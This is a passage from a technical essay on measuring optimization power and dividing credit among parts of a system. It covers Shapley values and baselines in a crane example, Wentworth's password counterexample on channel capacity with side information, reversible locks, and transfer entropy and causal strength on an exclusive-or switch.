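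A builder who pays for beams in slots should probably divide the probability rather than the bits. In his 2012 post *How to measure optimisation power*, Stuart Armstrong objects that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. A comment on the post gives an example in which every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to get one of those, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

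Lenders have the same problem when they explain the output of a credit model. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) compares Shapley values for a model's probability of default, its log odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of default and the chance of no default) and a yes-or-no decision. The same feature can have a positive value on one scale and a negative value on another. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), the order of the most important features also changes between log odds and probability.

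Changing the unit can change the sign of a crane operator's credit too. Suppose the operator ties the beam down whenever the power fails, which lowers the chance of success without power from 8% to 1%, and raises the chance with power from 50% to 100%. In probability, the operator's Shapley value is ½(−0.07 + 0.50) = 0.215. In bits, it is ½(−3 + 1) = −1, because dividing one chance by eight outweighs doubling the other.

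Probability and bits give more similar splits when the chances are close together. If the chance is 90% without power, 95% with power and random operation, and 100% with both parts, the operator gets 25% of the credit measured in probability and 24% measured in bits. In the crane example, by contrast, the largest chance is a million times the smallest.

### Why a heavier beam earns the crane more credit

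If the beam were so heavy that the wind swung it onto the rack only once in 2³⁰ lifts (about a billion), the unpowered chance of success would fall to 2⁻⁴⁰. The crane alone would then score 30 bits and the whole system 40, so the Shapley value would give the operator 5 bits, as before, and the crane 35. The operator's share would drop from a quarter to an eighth, even though the powered crane and its operator performed no differently.

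If the wind can never move the beam, the default chance is 0 and the score is undefined, because the formula divides by zero. As the default chance approaches 0, the crane's credit grows without limit while the operator's stays at 5 bits.

This happens whenever the effector is indispensable, in the sense that the chooser can't improve on the default without it. Write q for the default chance, r for the chance with the effector alone and s for the chance with both. The chooser alone leaves the chance at q, so the Shapley values in bits are

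chooser: ½ [log₂(q/q) + log₂(s/r)] = ½ log₂(s/r)

effector: ½ [log₂(r/q) + log₂(s/q)] = log₂(1/q) + ½ log₂(rs)

In bits, the default chance q cancels out of the chooser's credit, and the whole log₂(1/q) term goes to the effector. The same happens with marginal counterfactuals, which give the chooser log₂(s/r) and the effector log₂(s/q). In units of probability, the Shapley values are ½(s − r) for the chooser and ½(s + r) − q for the effector, so lowering an already tiny default chance hardly changes them. Even at q = 0, the operator gets 0.4995 and the crane 0.5005.

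Arguably the crane deserves the extra credit, since it moves a beam that would otherwise never move. But the jump from 15 bits to 35 came entirely from a fact about wind and heavy beams, and a crane that lifts both beams easily is no more impressive in one case than in the other.

The operator's credit in bits also depends on the surroundings. Armstrong credits Tim Tyler with observing that a larger space of possible solutions raises the score even if the solution is just as easy to find. A program designed to print the smallest number it can will print 0, and it scores more bits on a printer that allows twenty digits than on one that allows ten. Similarly, a rack with 1,048,576 slots would raise the operator's credit from 5 bits to 10, even if the operator only has to read the slot number off a label and type it in.

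Another comment on *How to measure optimisation power* compares subtracting two numbers with finding values that make a complicated logical formula true. Subtraction is easy, but nobody knows an efficient general method for the logical problem. If the two tasks are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either, success at each counts for the same number of bits. An operator who solves a hard puzzle to find the slot therefore gets the same 5 bits as one who reads the label.

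### Averaging before or after the logarithm

The 10 bits for the randomly operated crane depend on averaging before taking the logarithm. Random operation picks the right setting once in 1,024 lifts, so the chance of success averaged over all the settings is 2⁻¹⁰, and in the calculation above we took the logarithm of that average. If we took logarithms first, we would average 20 bits for the right setting with the logarithm of 0 for all the others, and get minus infinity.

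*Towards Measures of Optimisation* instead averages Yudkowsky's score for each outcome. Success scores 20 bits and failure, the worst outcome, scores 0. The randomly operated crane then averages 20/1,024, or about 0.02 bits, and the Shapley value gives the operator 9.99 bits and the crane 10.01. The split is again almost equal because, with only two outcomes, averaging the scores is the same as multiplying the probability of success by 20. So using bits is not enough to produce a split of 5 and 15.

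*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes a similar point about lending: the log odds of an average probability need not equal the average log odds. In its example, a borrower's log odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. The average log odds are 2, but the log odds of the average probability are about 1.05.

The order of averaging and scoring also matters for an unreliable operator. Suppose the operator of the powered crane works with full skill on half the days and moves the controls at random on the other half. The average of the daily scores is (20 + 10)/2 = 15 bits. The average chance of success is just over ½, which scores 19 bits. The operator's Shapley value is 2.5 bits if we average the scores and 4.5 bits if we average the chances.

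A follow-up to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, also from 2023, makes averaging a formal requirement. It looks for a measure that depends on the default distribution, on the distribution over outcomes that an action produces, and on a utility function, where the number of outcomes is finite. It sets six conditions:

- The measure is continuous in all three of these inputs.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change it.
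- Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change it.
- It is 0 if the action leaves expected utility at the default level.
- An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
- If a random draw decides between two actions, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities. The follow-up calls this *convex-linearity*.

The six conditions are compatible, although the theorem is often described as an impossibility result. A measure satisfies all of them if and only if it is the expected value, under the action's distribution, of a rescaled and shifted version of the utility function. The shift must make the expected value 0 under the default distribution. The rescaling must be positive, vary continuously with the default and the utility function, and give the same result for utility functions that differ only in scale or by an added constant.

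The impossibility arises from a seventh, informal condition, that the measure be "interesting and not weird", which rules out measures that merely restate expected utility. The follow-up treats the theorem as moderately strong evidence that no measure meets all seven conditions, but not as proof, because some subtler choice of scale might turn out to be interesting.

If the crane's success has a utility of 1 and its failure a utility of 0, the theorem implies that any measure meeting the six conditions equals the increase in the probability of success times a positive number that is the same for every coalition. Every such measure therefore divides the credit as probability does, with almost exactly half each for the operator and the crane. The score that produced 5 and 15 bits fails convex-linearity, as the example of the unreliable operator showed, so anyone who prefers that split has to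 give up that condition.

Averaging Yudkowsky's scores satisfies convex-linearity but fails other conditions. The follow-up gives an example with three outcomes, equally likely by default, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that always leads to the outcome with utility 3 scores 0.58 bits. A coin toss between the outcomes with utilities 0 and 4 scores 0.79 bits, although its expected utility is only 2.

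Scott Garrabrant proposed a measure that gives up convex-linearity but keeps the other five conditions. It is the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would do at least as well as the action did. The follow-up measures disturbance by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, here in bits. In the direction it uses, an operator who never fails gets an infinite score, because failure has some probability under the default distribution and none under the operator. If the operator instead fails once in 1,024 lifts, the whole system scores almost exactly 10 bits and the randomly operated crane scores 0.0014. The operator and the crane then get about 5 bits each, so this measure in bits also splits the credit almost equally.

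### What "no operator" means

So far we have treated a missing operator as random operation, but a crane with nobody at the controls normally stands idle. If we use an idle crane as the baseline, only the wind can move the beam when the powered crane has no operator, and the chance of success is 2⁻²⁰. The crane's value without an operator falls from 10 bits to 0, so neither part has any value alone, and the Shapley value gives each 10 bits. The operator's credit doubles because it now includes half the credit for moving the beam at all, as well as half the credit for choosing the slot.

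People who explain the predictions of machine-learning models also have to decide what a part's absence means, because most models can't run with an input missing. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) separates the choice of how to remove an input from the choice of how to summarize the effect of removing it. The survey in *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) shows that methods can summarize the effect in the same way but use different baselines. Among methods that remove one input at a time, some set it to zero, some draw a value from the data, and others train a separate model without it. Methods based on the Shapley value are just as varied. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) combined the options into 80 methods, 68 of them new.

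*From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) lists the main ways to replace a missing input. We can use a fixed reference value, such as leaving the crane's controls in neutral, or draw a setting from a uniform distribution, which is the random operation we began with. We can also draw from the *marginal distribution*, which uses the settings in their usual proportions, as if someone repeated a lift picked at random from the logbook. If a quarter of all beams go to this slot, that succeeds a quarter of the time. A draw from the *conditional distribution* also takes account of the other inputs. If the logbook records each beam's label, and we repeat a past lift of a beam with the same label, the setting will be right every time.

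We can also replace the operator with another person. The table gives the Shapley values for each case, with an unpowered chance of 2⁻²⁰ throughout.

| In place of the operator | Crane's chance of success | Operator and crane, in bits | Operator and crane, in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls in neutral | 2⁻²⁰ | 10 and 10 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| A random setting | 2⁻¹⁰ | 5 and 15 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
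| A random past lift | ¼ | 1 and 19 | 0.375 and 0.625 |
| An apprentice who is right half the time | ½ | 0.5 and 19.5 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| A past lift with the same label, or an equally skilled deputy | 1 | 0 and 20 | 0 and 1 |

Switching the baseline from an idle crane to random operation changes the split less if we measure credit in probability rather than bits. But replacing random operation with an apprentice still halves the operator's credit in probability.

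The crane example also has a counterpart to training a separate model without an input. A firm that knew it would have no operator might fit the crane with an automatic controller. If the controller never missed, the operator would get no credit, as with the deputy. Unlike the other baselines, this one lets the rest of the system adapt to the operator's absence.

The crane needs a baseline too. Suppose the alternative to a powered crane is a gang of labourers with ropes, who aim for whichever slot they are told to and get the beam onto the rack one time in four. They succeed a quarter of the time when the skilled operator directs them, and once in 4,096 attempts when the directions are random. With the randomly directed gang as the baseline, the operator alone is worth 10 bits, the crane alone 2 and both together 12. The interaction term is 0, so marginal counterfactuals and Shapley values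 both credit the operator and the crane with the same amounts they are worth alone. With an unpowered crane as the baseline, the crane got three times as much credit as the operator.

With the gang as the default, the unit also determines whether the parts interact. The operator multiplies the chance of success by 1,024 with either the gang or the crane, and the crane multiplies it by 4 with either kind of directions. Logarithms turn these multiplications into sums, so contributions measured in bits add up, as Lewontin's condition requires, like those of two men laying bricks. Measured in probability, the interaction term is 0.75, most of the total, and the Shapley value gives the operator 0.62 and the crane 0.38.

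Comparing the operator with controls left in neutral measures what the site loses when nobody turns up, while comparing them with a deputy or an apprentice measures what it loses if this particular operator leaves. Random operation separates choosing the slot from setting the crane in motion, so it is the natural baseline for crediting the operator only with choosing.

### Whether the default is the whole problem

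The commenter who compared a button for the best possible world with a button for a taco argues that finding the default distribution is the entire problem. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so the default should make it less probable in the desert. But constructing that default requires knowing how hard a taco is to get in each place, which is close to what we wanted to measure. The crane example supports this argument, because whether the operator got 5 bits or 10 depended mostly on what we assumed an unattended crane does.

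Armstrong's objections suggest the same conclusion. In *How to measure optimisation power*, he asks what "a million random tries" means when someone calls a solution one in a million. He also asks how we can treat a world with the optimizer and a world without it as having the same outcome, since the optimizer's presence is itself a difference. To treat them as the same, we have to ignore some details. In the crane example, we looked only at the slot where the beam ended up, not at whether anyone was sitting in the cab.

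Defenders of the measure reply that it is meant to depend on a prior, the probabilities one assigns before seeing the evidence. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky describes it as how surprised you would be by an event if you assumed no optimizers were around, which is why highly optimized events are evidence of optimizers. One defender imagines a robot that tidies a room. If you think the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, a tidy room scores 11 bits. If you become more confident that it would have stayed untidy, the robot scores more. Anyone who doesn't trust an imagined comparison can set up the same messy room with and without the robot and compare the results.

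Yudkowsky accepts that the score varies with the observer. People who assume a certain level of intelligence give "obvious" solutions a high probability, so those solutions get low scores, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would find them very hard. A site manager who assumes any competent person could place the beam is using the deputy as a baseline, and gives the operator no credit.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the argument from surprise is incomplete, because evidence for an optimizer depends on how probable the event would be with the optimizer as well as without it. If we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that there is none. Suppose we rank all 1,024 slots and find the beam in the second best. Random operation would do at least that well only twice in 1,024 lifts, so the result scores 9 bits. But an operator who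 never misses would not have put the beam there, so the result is evidence that somebody else was operating the crane.

The reply does give the bits a definite meaning when the beam is in the right slot. An observer who knows the crane had power, but not whether a skilled operator or a child playing with the levers was in the cab, gets 10 bits of evidence for the operator. If the alternative is an empty cab, the evidence is 20 bits. Both figures are correct because they compare the operator with different alternatives, and they equal the operator's marginal counterfactuals on the two baselines. The Shapley value of 5 bits is the average of 10 bits for an observer who knows the crane had power and 0 bits for one who knows it had none, and who therefore learns nothing from the beam's position about who was in the cab. It doesn't correspond to the evidence that any one observer has.

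## A password and a data channel: little information, large effect

John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, conjectured that a system that observes some extra bits about its surroundings can perform at most that many extra bits of optimization. He then found a counterexample in which knowing a 50-bit password lets a system exceed this limit by a factor of 20,000.

### Optimization as channel capacity

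Wentworth's set-up has four random variables. The goal G is a long string of fair coin tosses, which stands for whatever the system is asked to bring about. The observation O is a fact about the surroundings that is independent of G. The system chooses its action A based on G and O. The outcome Y depends on A, O and perhaps noise. The number of *bits of optimization* is the largest mutual information between G and Y that any method of choosing actions can achieve.

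Suppose a porter gets a slip of paper naming one of eight rooms, picked at random, and delivers a parcel there. Anyone who sees where the parcel is can tell which room the slip named, so the porter performs 3 bits of optimization. If a locked corridor leaves only two rooms within reach, the porter can perform at most 1 bit.

Wentworth's definition measures how wide a range of results a system can produce on request, whereas Yudkowsky's measure scores one result against a fixed ranking. A machine that always brings about the best possible world scores very high on Yudkowsky's measure but 0 on Wentworth's, because the outcome never depends on the request. A system can also score well on Wentworth's measure without doing what was requested. For example, a porter who always delivers to the room opposite the one on the slip still scores 3 bits.

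Engineers use the same quantity for communication. Treat G as a message, A as the signal sent, O as interference on the line and Y as the signal received. The largest achievable mutual information is then the *channel capacity*, the number of bits that can reliably get through per use. The unusual feature is that the sender sees the interference and the receiver doesn't. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had already found the capacity for this case. His formula, as Jafar explains in *Capacity with Causal and Non-Causal Side Information*, is

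C = max MI(T;Y)

where T is a rule assigning an action to each possible observation, and the maximum is over all ways of picking such rules at random. Wentworth arrived at the same expression and called T a policy. If C(sighted) is the capacity when sighted policies are allowed, and C(blind) is the capacity when only blind ones are, the conjecture was that

C(sighted) − C(blind) ≤ H(O)

so that observing a fair bit could add at most 1 bit of capacity. When an outcome is the exclusive-or of the action and an observed bit, the observation raises the capacity from 0 to 1, exactly the conjectured limit.

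### Dividing a million bits

In Wentworth's counterexample, a random 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million bits. The password is the observation O. The sender's action consists of a million-bit message and a guess at the password. If the guess is right, the channel outputs the message. Otherwise, it outputs 0.

A sender who knows the 50-bit password can send all million bits. Without it, the sender has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of guessing right, about 1 in 10¹⁵, so the capacity is 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000, or about a billionth of a bit. Observing the password's 50 bits therefore increases the capacity by almost exactly a million bits.

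The two parts that share the credit are the password and the channel. The channel alone is worth a billionth of a bit, the password alone is worth 0 bits, and together they are worth 1,000,000 bits. The interaction term is the joint value minus the channel's billionth of a bit. Each part's marginal counterfactual is therefore about a million bits, and each part's Shapley value is about 500,000 bits. The channel's Shapley value is a billionth of a bit larger than the password's.

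The sender should use the million, rather than the password's 50 bits, when deciding how carefully to guard the password, since that is the capacity lost if the sender forgets it. Somebody who knows the password would lose the channel's million if the cable were cut. The half-million share would be useful if one firm owned the password and another owned the cable, and they had to divide a fee for the traffic. The password's 50 bits determine how long it takes to dictate it over the telephone and how many guesses a thief might need.

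The 50 bits are the information the sender takes in. If we instead measure credit by the information that reaches the outcome, the password gets no credit. The delivered message reveals nothing about the password that let it through, so the mutual information between them is 0. All the information in the message came from the goal G, which the sender had from the start. A 50-bit password can therefore have a million-bit effect without creating any information.

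Whether the sender *has* the password does affect the output. Suppose the sender has it half the time, at random. The output then reveals whether the sender had it, because a message comes through with the password and a 0 without it. Having the password therefore gets 1 bit of credit, like the switch on a reliable motor. So an information-flow scheme can credit the password with 50 bits, 1 bit or 0, depending on which variables it compares.

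Making the password longer increases its information but has little effect on the other two measures. The table shows approximate values, in bits, for the same million-bit channel.

| Length of the password | Capacity without the password | Password's counterfactual | Password's Shapley value | Channel's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 750,000 |
| 10 bits | 977 | 999,023 | 499,512 | 500,488 |
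| 50 bits | 0.000000001 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |

A sender who learns a 50-bit password one bit at a time doubles the capacity with each bit. The first bit adds about a billionth of a bit, and the last adds 500,000. It would be odd to credit the last bit with half the achievement, because any of the 50 could have come last. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging each part's contribution over all possible orders. If we treat the channel and the 50 password bits as 51 separate parts, each password bit gets about 19,200 bits of credit and the channel gets about 39,200. The channel got 500,000 when the password counted as one part, so the choice of parts matters here as much as it did for the motor. The channel still gets twice as much credit as any one password bit, because a sender can guess a missing bit but can do nothing without the channel.

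### What one observed bit can add

A large effect doesn't require a long password, as Wentworth showed with an example that has a single observed bit. The sender transmits an n-bit number, and the observation is a fair bit that determines whether the channel passes even numbers or odd ones. Numbers of the other kind come out as 0, so the number's last binary digit is in effect a one-bit password. A sender who sees the bit can always choose a number that passes, which leaves n − 1 bits free for the message. A sender who doesn't see it loses half the messages and gets about n/2 bits through, so observing one bit roughly doubles the capacity.

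Jafar had already used almost the same channel, in work he presented in 2005, to prove that giving the sender one bit can improve capacity by an unbounded amount. His channel has 2N possible inputs, and a blocked input produces a special erasure symbol instead of a 0. The capacity is log₂(N + 1) for a sender who sees the bit and ½ log₂ N + ½ for one who doesn't. With 1,024 inputs, the capacities are about 9 bits and exactly 5 bits, so seeing the bit adds about 4 bits. With 2^1,000,000 inputs, it adds about 499,999.

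How much a bit adds to capacity depends on who gets it and when. Jafar proves that a bit given to the receiver can never add more than 1 bit of capacity, so Wentworth's conjecture would have been correct for receivers. On the largest channel above, telling the receiver which kind of number will pass adds half a bit, by the same calculation. The receiver can interpret an erasure a little better but can't undo it. Telling the sender one step late adds nothing, because this channel's past settings don't help predict the next one. The same fair bit can thus add 499,999 bits, half a bit or 0, although its entropy is 1 bit in all three cases.

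After the password example refuted his conjecture, Wentworth asked what the limit was and guessed that an observed bit could roughly double the capacity. Jafar's result for receivers is enough to prove something close to this. Let C₁ be the sighted capacity and C₀ the blind capacity, and suppose the observed bit is fair.

1. Tell the receiver the bit as well as the sender. This can't reduce the capacity below C₁. With both of them informed, the capacity is the average over the bit's two values, so for at least one value the channel can carry C₁ or more.
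2. Now blindfold the sender, who can still act as if the bit had that better value. This is right half the time, and the receiver knows when, so at least C₁/2 gets through.
3. Finally, stop telling the receiver. By Jafar's theorem this costs at most 1 bit, so C₀ is at least C₁/2 − 1.

Rearranging gives C₁ ≤ 2C₀ + 2, so observing a fair bit can at most double the capacity and add 2 bits. The added constant is necessary because the capacity in the exclusive-or example starts at 0, and doubling 0 gives 0. For n fair bits, the same steps give C₁ ≤ 2ⁿ(C₀ + n). Jafar showed that the improvement is unbounded in absolute terms, but these inequalities bound it relative to the capacity without the observation.

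In these examples, the extra information is about the channel. *On the Power of Cooperation* (2014) gives a case where it is about another sender's message. Two senders share a channel, and each transmits one of 2ᵐ symbols. A table marks every pair of symbols as good or bad. The receiver sees good pairs intact but gets only an erasure for bad ones. Most pairs are bad, so senders who can't coordinate can send at most about 1.24m bits in total.

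The paper then adds a helper who sees both messages and sends a short hint of δ bits. The first sender transmits an m-bit message unchanged. The second sender's message is δ bits shorter and identifies a block of 2^δ neighbouring symbols, and the hint specifies a symbol in that block that makes a good pair. The table is built so that every block contains such a symbol. Together the senders transmit 2m − δ bits, a gain of about 0.76m − δ. The hint need only be slightly longer than log₂ m bits. If m were a million, a hint of about 25 bits would add some 760,000 bits, although the theorem guarantees this only for sufficiently large m.

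*On the Power of Cooperation* shows that if the two senders can only exchange bits directly, the gain is at most the number of bits they exchange. The helper's hint is worth more because it takes both messages into account at once. This is further evidence that the number of bits in a hint is a poor guide to its worth.

### What the lock needs from the world

The password is useful only because a lock already responds to it. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) examined what else this requires, using a toy world made of a single string of bits. The person acting can set the bits in one region and read those in another, and wants to write a message into a third. A fixed list of instructions, representing the laws of physics, then transforms the string. Every instruction must be reversible, because physics doesn't seem to destroy information at the microscopic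 level.

Wentworth's lock breaks this rule, since a wrong guess wipes out the message. Copying the message into the target region would break it too, by overwriting what was there. So the lock that dr s builds swaps bits instead. In its simplest form it compares two bits, b₁ and b₂, and exchanges b₃ and b₄ if they match. It needs two "fuel" bits, f₁ and f₂, which start as 0 and 1, and it uses one kind of gate, which swaps two bits if a third bit is 1:

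1. If b₁ is 1, swap f₁ and f₂.
2. If b₂ is 1, swap f₁ and f₂.
3. If f₂ is 1, swap b₃ and b₄.

When b₁ and b₂ match, the first two steps swap the fuel bits twice or not at all, so f₂ is still 1 and the third step moves the message bit into place. When b₁ and b₂ differ, the first two steps swap the fuel bits once, so f₂ becomes 0 and the third step doesn't move the message bit.

The fuel bits end up in a state that depends on b₁ and b₂, so dr s counts them as used up. In this small case, repeating steps 1 and 2 after the swap avoids the loss by undoing their effect on the fuel bits, which return to their starting values. The world still has to supply two bits in a known state at the start.

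Knowing the rules also takes information. An instruction has to specify which bits it acts on, and in a world of 2²¹ bits (about two million), each address takes 21 bits. The three-step lock uses nine addresses, or 189 bits, to move a one-bit message. A more powerful gate that compares and swaps in one step needs no fuel and uses four addresses per message bit. Listed one by one, its instructions for a million-bit message would take 84 million bits. This is the basis for the post's claim that knowledge of the rules, written out in full, always exceeds the optimization it makes possible.

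But the instructions are nearly identical, so they can be written as a loop that starts at these four addresses and repeats a million times. That takes about 104 bits. Real laws of nature are regular in the same way. Somebody who steals a bank password also doesn't need to know the bank's source code. dr s concludes that there is no strict limit on how much optimization one observed bit can make possible, if the world is already arranged to respond to it.

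A person who knows only some of the rules gradually loses control. If a fraction u of the instructions is unknown, each unknown instruction may scramble a bit the person was relying on. In a world of N bits, the number still under control after t instructions falls as e^(−ut/N). With 1% of the instructions unknown, the person loses control of half the bits after about 69N instructions.

In the discussion of Wentworth's question, one reader objected that locks are artificial and that the world as a whole doesn't respond to secret formulas. Another pointed to the catalyst used to make ammonia for fertilizer. Knowing which catalyst to use takes few bits but affects the food supply of billions. In reply, dr s said that this is knowledge of laws, whereas a password is knowledge of the present state of one part of the world. That distinction seems right, but it doesn't rescue the conjecture. It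 does suggest that counting only the password's 50 bits leaves out some of the credit, because the sender also relies on knowledge of how the lock works and on someone having made it work that way.

### Giving credit to the builder

A reader of the post by dr s took this further, using the example of a switch that determines which of two very specific futures comes about. The reader argued that whoever built the switch had done nearly all the optimizing by narrowing the world down to two possibilities, leaving just 1 bit of optimization to the switch.

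We can check this with the score used for the crane, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the default chance. Suppose the switch selects between two futures, each with a default chance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and one of them is the goal. Building the switch and setting it at random succeeds half the time, which scores 999 bits. Setting it correctly raises the score to 1,000 bits. The person at the switch therefore has a marginal counterfactual of 1 bit and a Shapley value of ½ bit, while the builder has a marginal counterfactual of 1,000 bits and a Shapley value of 999½ bits. So the reader is right about this switch, and Wentworth's measure is consistent with this, since a choice between two futures has a capacity of 1 bit.

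The password case is different, as dr s pointed out in reply. Whoever opens the lock can then set a million bits freely. The builder made it possible to send any message but didn't choose one, and couldn't have without knowing the sender's goal.

The builder is still necessary, so we can add it to the division as a third part. The total remains a million bits with all three parts, and is practically 0 if the password, the channel or the builder is missing. The table gives each part's credit in bits.

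| Rule | Password | Channel | Builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal counterfactual | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Shapley value | 333,333 | 333,333 | 333,333 |
| Shapley value, using only orders with the builder before the channel | 333,333 | 666,667 | 0 |
| Mutual information with the delivered message | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counterfactual credits for the password and the channel don't change, but the three credits now sum to three million. Under the Shapley value, the builder gets a third of the password's earlier credit and a third of the channel's. We could include the builder's teacher and the copper miner for similar reasons, and each addition would shrink the password's share further, just as listing more motor parts shrank the switch's.

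The third row accounts for the fact that a channel can't exist before somebody builds it, whereas a switch and a motor can be put together in either order. If we leave out the impossible orders, three remain: builder, channel, password; builder, password, channel; and password, builder, channel. The password completes the system in one of them and the channel in two. The builder never completes it, because the channel always comes later, so respecting the order of events gives the builder no credit, which is the opposite of what the reader wanted.

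Mutual information assigns the builder no credit because the builder's work, like a motor that never fails, doesn't vary. A scheme that counted the information needed to specify the lock would give the builder some credit, but perhaps only a few hundred bits if the design is as regular as the loop above. Even with the password's 50 bits added, the total would still be far below a million bits.

Whether to include the builder depends on the baseline. If someone is deciding today whether to change the password, the lock exists whatever they do, so the builder's work belongs in the baseline. A company deciding whether to pay for another such channel is comparing it with a world without one, so it has to count the builder.

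## Two bits joined by exclusive-or: information that neither part carries alone

Many staircases have a light with one switch at the bottom and another at the top. The light is on only when the switches are in different positions. Let A be the position of the bottom switch, which somebody is about to set, O the position of the top switch, and Y the state of the light, each coded as 0 or 1. Then Y is the exclusive-or of A and O. Wentworth used the same function as an example for his capacity measure, with A as the action and O as the observation.

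Suppose A and O are independent and each equals 1 with probability 1/2. Flipping either switch always changes the light, but if you know only the bottom switch's position, the light is still equally likely to be on or off, so MI(A;Y) = 0. The same is true of the top switch. The two positions together determine whether the light is on, so they jointly carry 1 bit of information about it.

We can define the coalition value v(S) as the mutual information between the bits in S and the outcome. Then v(A) and v(O) are 0, v(AO) is 1, and the interaction term is 1 bit. These are the same coalition values as for the switch and the motor, so the Shapley value again gives each part ½ and the marginal counterfactual gives each part 1. The mutual information between each staircase switch alone and the outcome is 0, whereas the switch on a reliable motor carried the whole bit.

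These zeros depend on each switch being equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the top switch is at 0 nine times in ten, the bottom switch predicts the light nine times in ten and carries 0.53 bits of information about it. The top switch still carries none on its own, because the bottom switch is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The Shapley value then gives 0.77 bits to the bottom switch and 0.23 to the top one, although flipping either switch still changes the light every time.

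### Transfer entropy

Mutual information is the same in both directions, and two processes can share it merely because they have a common history or respond to the same input. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, wanted a measure that would exclude these cases and show which of two processes was driving the other. His *transfer entropy* compares two predictions of a process's next state, one from its own past and one that also uses the past of the other process:

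TE(X→Y) = H(next Y | past Y) − H(next Y | past Y, past X)

Transfer entropy is a *conditional mutual information* (*Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning*, 2025). It measures how many bits of information X's past provides about Y's next state when Y's past is already known. Schreiber applied it to the heart rate and breath rate of a sleeping patient with sleep apnea. Time-delayed mutual information was almost the same in both directions, but transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath over a wide range of scales. He added that both signals could be responding to a common trigger.

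To apply transfer entropy to the exclusive-or, we have to turn the bits into processes. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) does this in two ways. In one, two random processes determine a third, as if somebody reset both staircase switches every minute and the light responded a minute later. Neither switch alone helps to predict the light, nor does the light's past, so the transfer entropy from each switch is 0.

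In the other case, one of the inputs is the outcome's own previous state. A touch lamp works like this, because each tap reverses its state. If somebody taps the lamp in half of all minutes, at random, the transfer entropy from the taps to the lamp is 1 bit. The transfer entropy for the same exclusive-or is therefore 0 or 1 bit, depending on whether the second input counts as part of the outcome's past.

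James and his co-authors argue that the lamp's 1 bit is not a flow from the taps, because they define information flow as information in the present outcome whose cause lies solely in the other process's past. This bit comes from both inputs together, and the taps alone don't predict the lamp. If we start with the taps and then add the lamp's previous state, the previous state gets credit for the whole bit. If we reverse the order, the taps get the credit.

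They trace the mistake to treating conditioning as subtraction. Conditioning on O takes O into account rather than removing its influence, and so can raise A's information about the outcome from 0 to 1 bit. A refinement called causation entropy, or conditional transfer entropy, also conditions on the past of the other input. It gives each staircase switch 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits of credit for a light with only 1 bit of entropy.

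James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of how much one process reduces uncertainty about another, and object only to reading it as a flow from one place to another. But that reading is the one that matters for dividing credit. Each of the two 1-bit credits is a marginal counterfactual, so adding them counts the interaction term twice.

### Forcing a bit and cutting an arrow

Transfer entropy uses only records of what happened, which don't always show which part influenced which. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) describes two processes that start in opposite states. In one system, each process copies the other's last state. In a second system, each reverses its own. Both systems produce the same alternating record, so the transfer entropy is 0 in both, although the processes exchange information only in the first.

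Transfer entropy still understates the influence when the copying has small errors. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, let each process copy the other imperfectly. If each copies correctly 99% of the time, their formulas give a transfer entropy of 0.06 bits, although each new state shares 0.92 bits of information with the state it was copied from.

Ay and Polani solve this by intervening. To find the *information flow* from A to Y, they force A into each of its states, each as often as it normally occurs, and calculate the mutual information between the forced states and the outcome. They can also force a third variable to stay fixed, which they call imposing it. With each process's own past imposed, the flow is 1 bit when the processes copy each other and 0 when they don't.

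For the staircase light, the flow from the bottom switch is 0 if the top switch varies at random and 1 bit if we hold it in either position. Holding a variable fixed can therefore increase information flow. Ay and Polani show this with two bits that copy a fair bit. The outcome is the exclusive-or of the copies, so it is always 0 and has no mutual information with the original bit. If we hold one copy fixed, the flow from the original bit to the outcome is 1 bit.

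So the definition gives two answers for the bottom switch. Janzing and his co-authors object to the 0, because a strength of 0 should mean that we can delete the arrow from A to Y in a causal diagram. To calculate their own measure, *causal strength*, they treat the arrow as a wire, cut it, and feed the open end with random values in the source's usual proportions. They then calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original distribution of all the variables and the new one.

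On the staircase, only four of the eight combinations of A, O and Y can occur, each with probability ¼. If the wire from A is cut and replaced with a random input, all eight can occur, each with probability ⅛. This halves the probability of each of the original four, so the divergence is 1 bit. Cutting the wire from O also gives 1 bit, and so does cutting both. The random input is the same baseline as repeating a random past lift in place of the crane operator.

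Janzing and colleagues wanted to distinguish weak arrows in a causal diagram from strong ones so that they could leave the weak ones out. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) states that they did not intend causal strength to measure contribution. For their purpose, it is therefore not a defect that the two arrows each have a strength of 1 bit when their joint strength is also 1 bit. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) draws a related distinction between Ay and Polani's measure, which concerns variables, and causal strength, which concerns the arrows between them.

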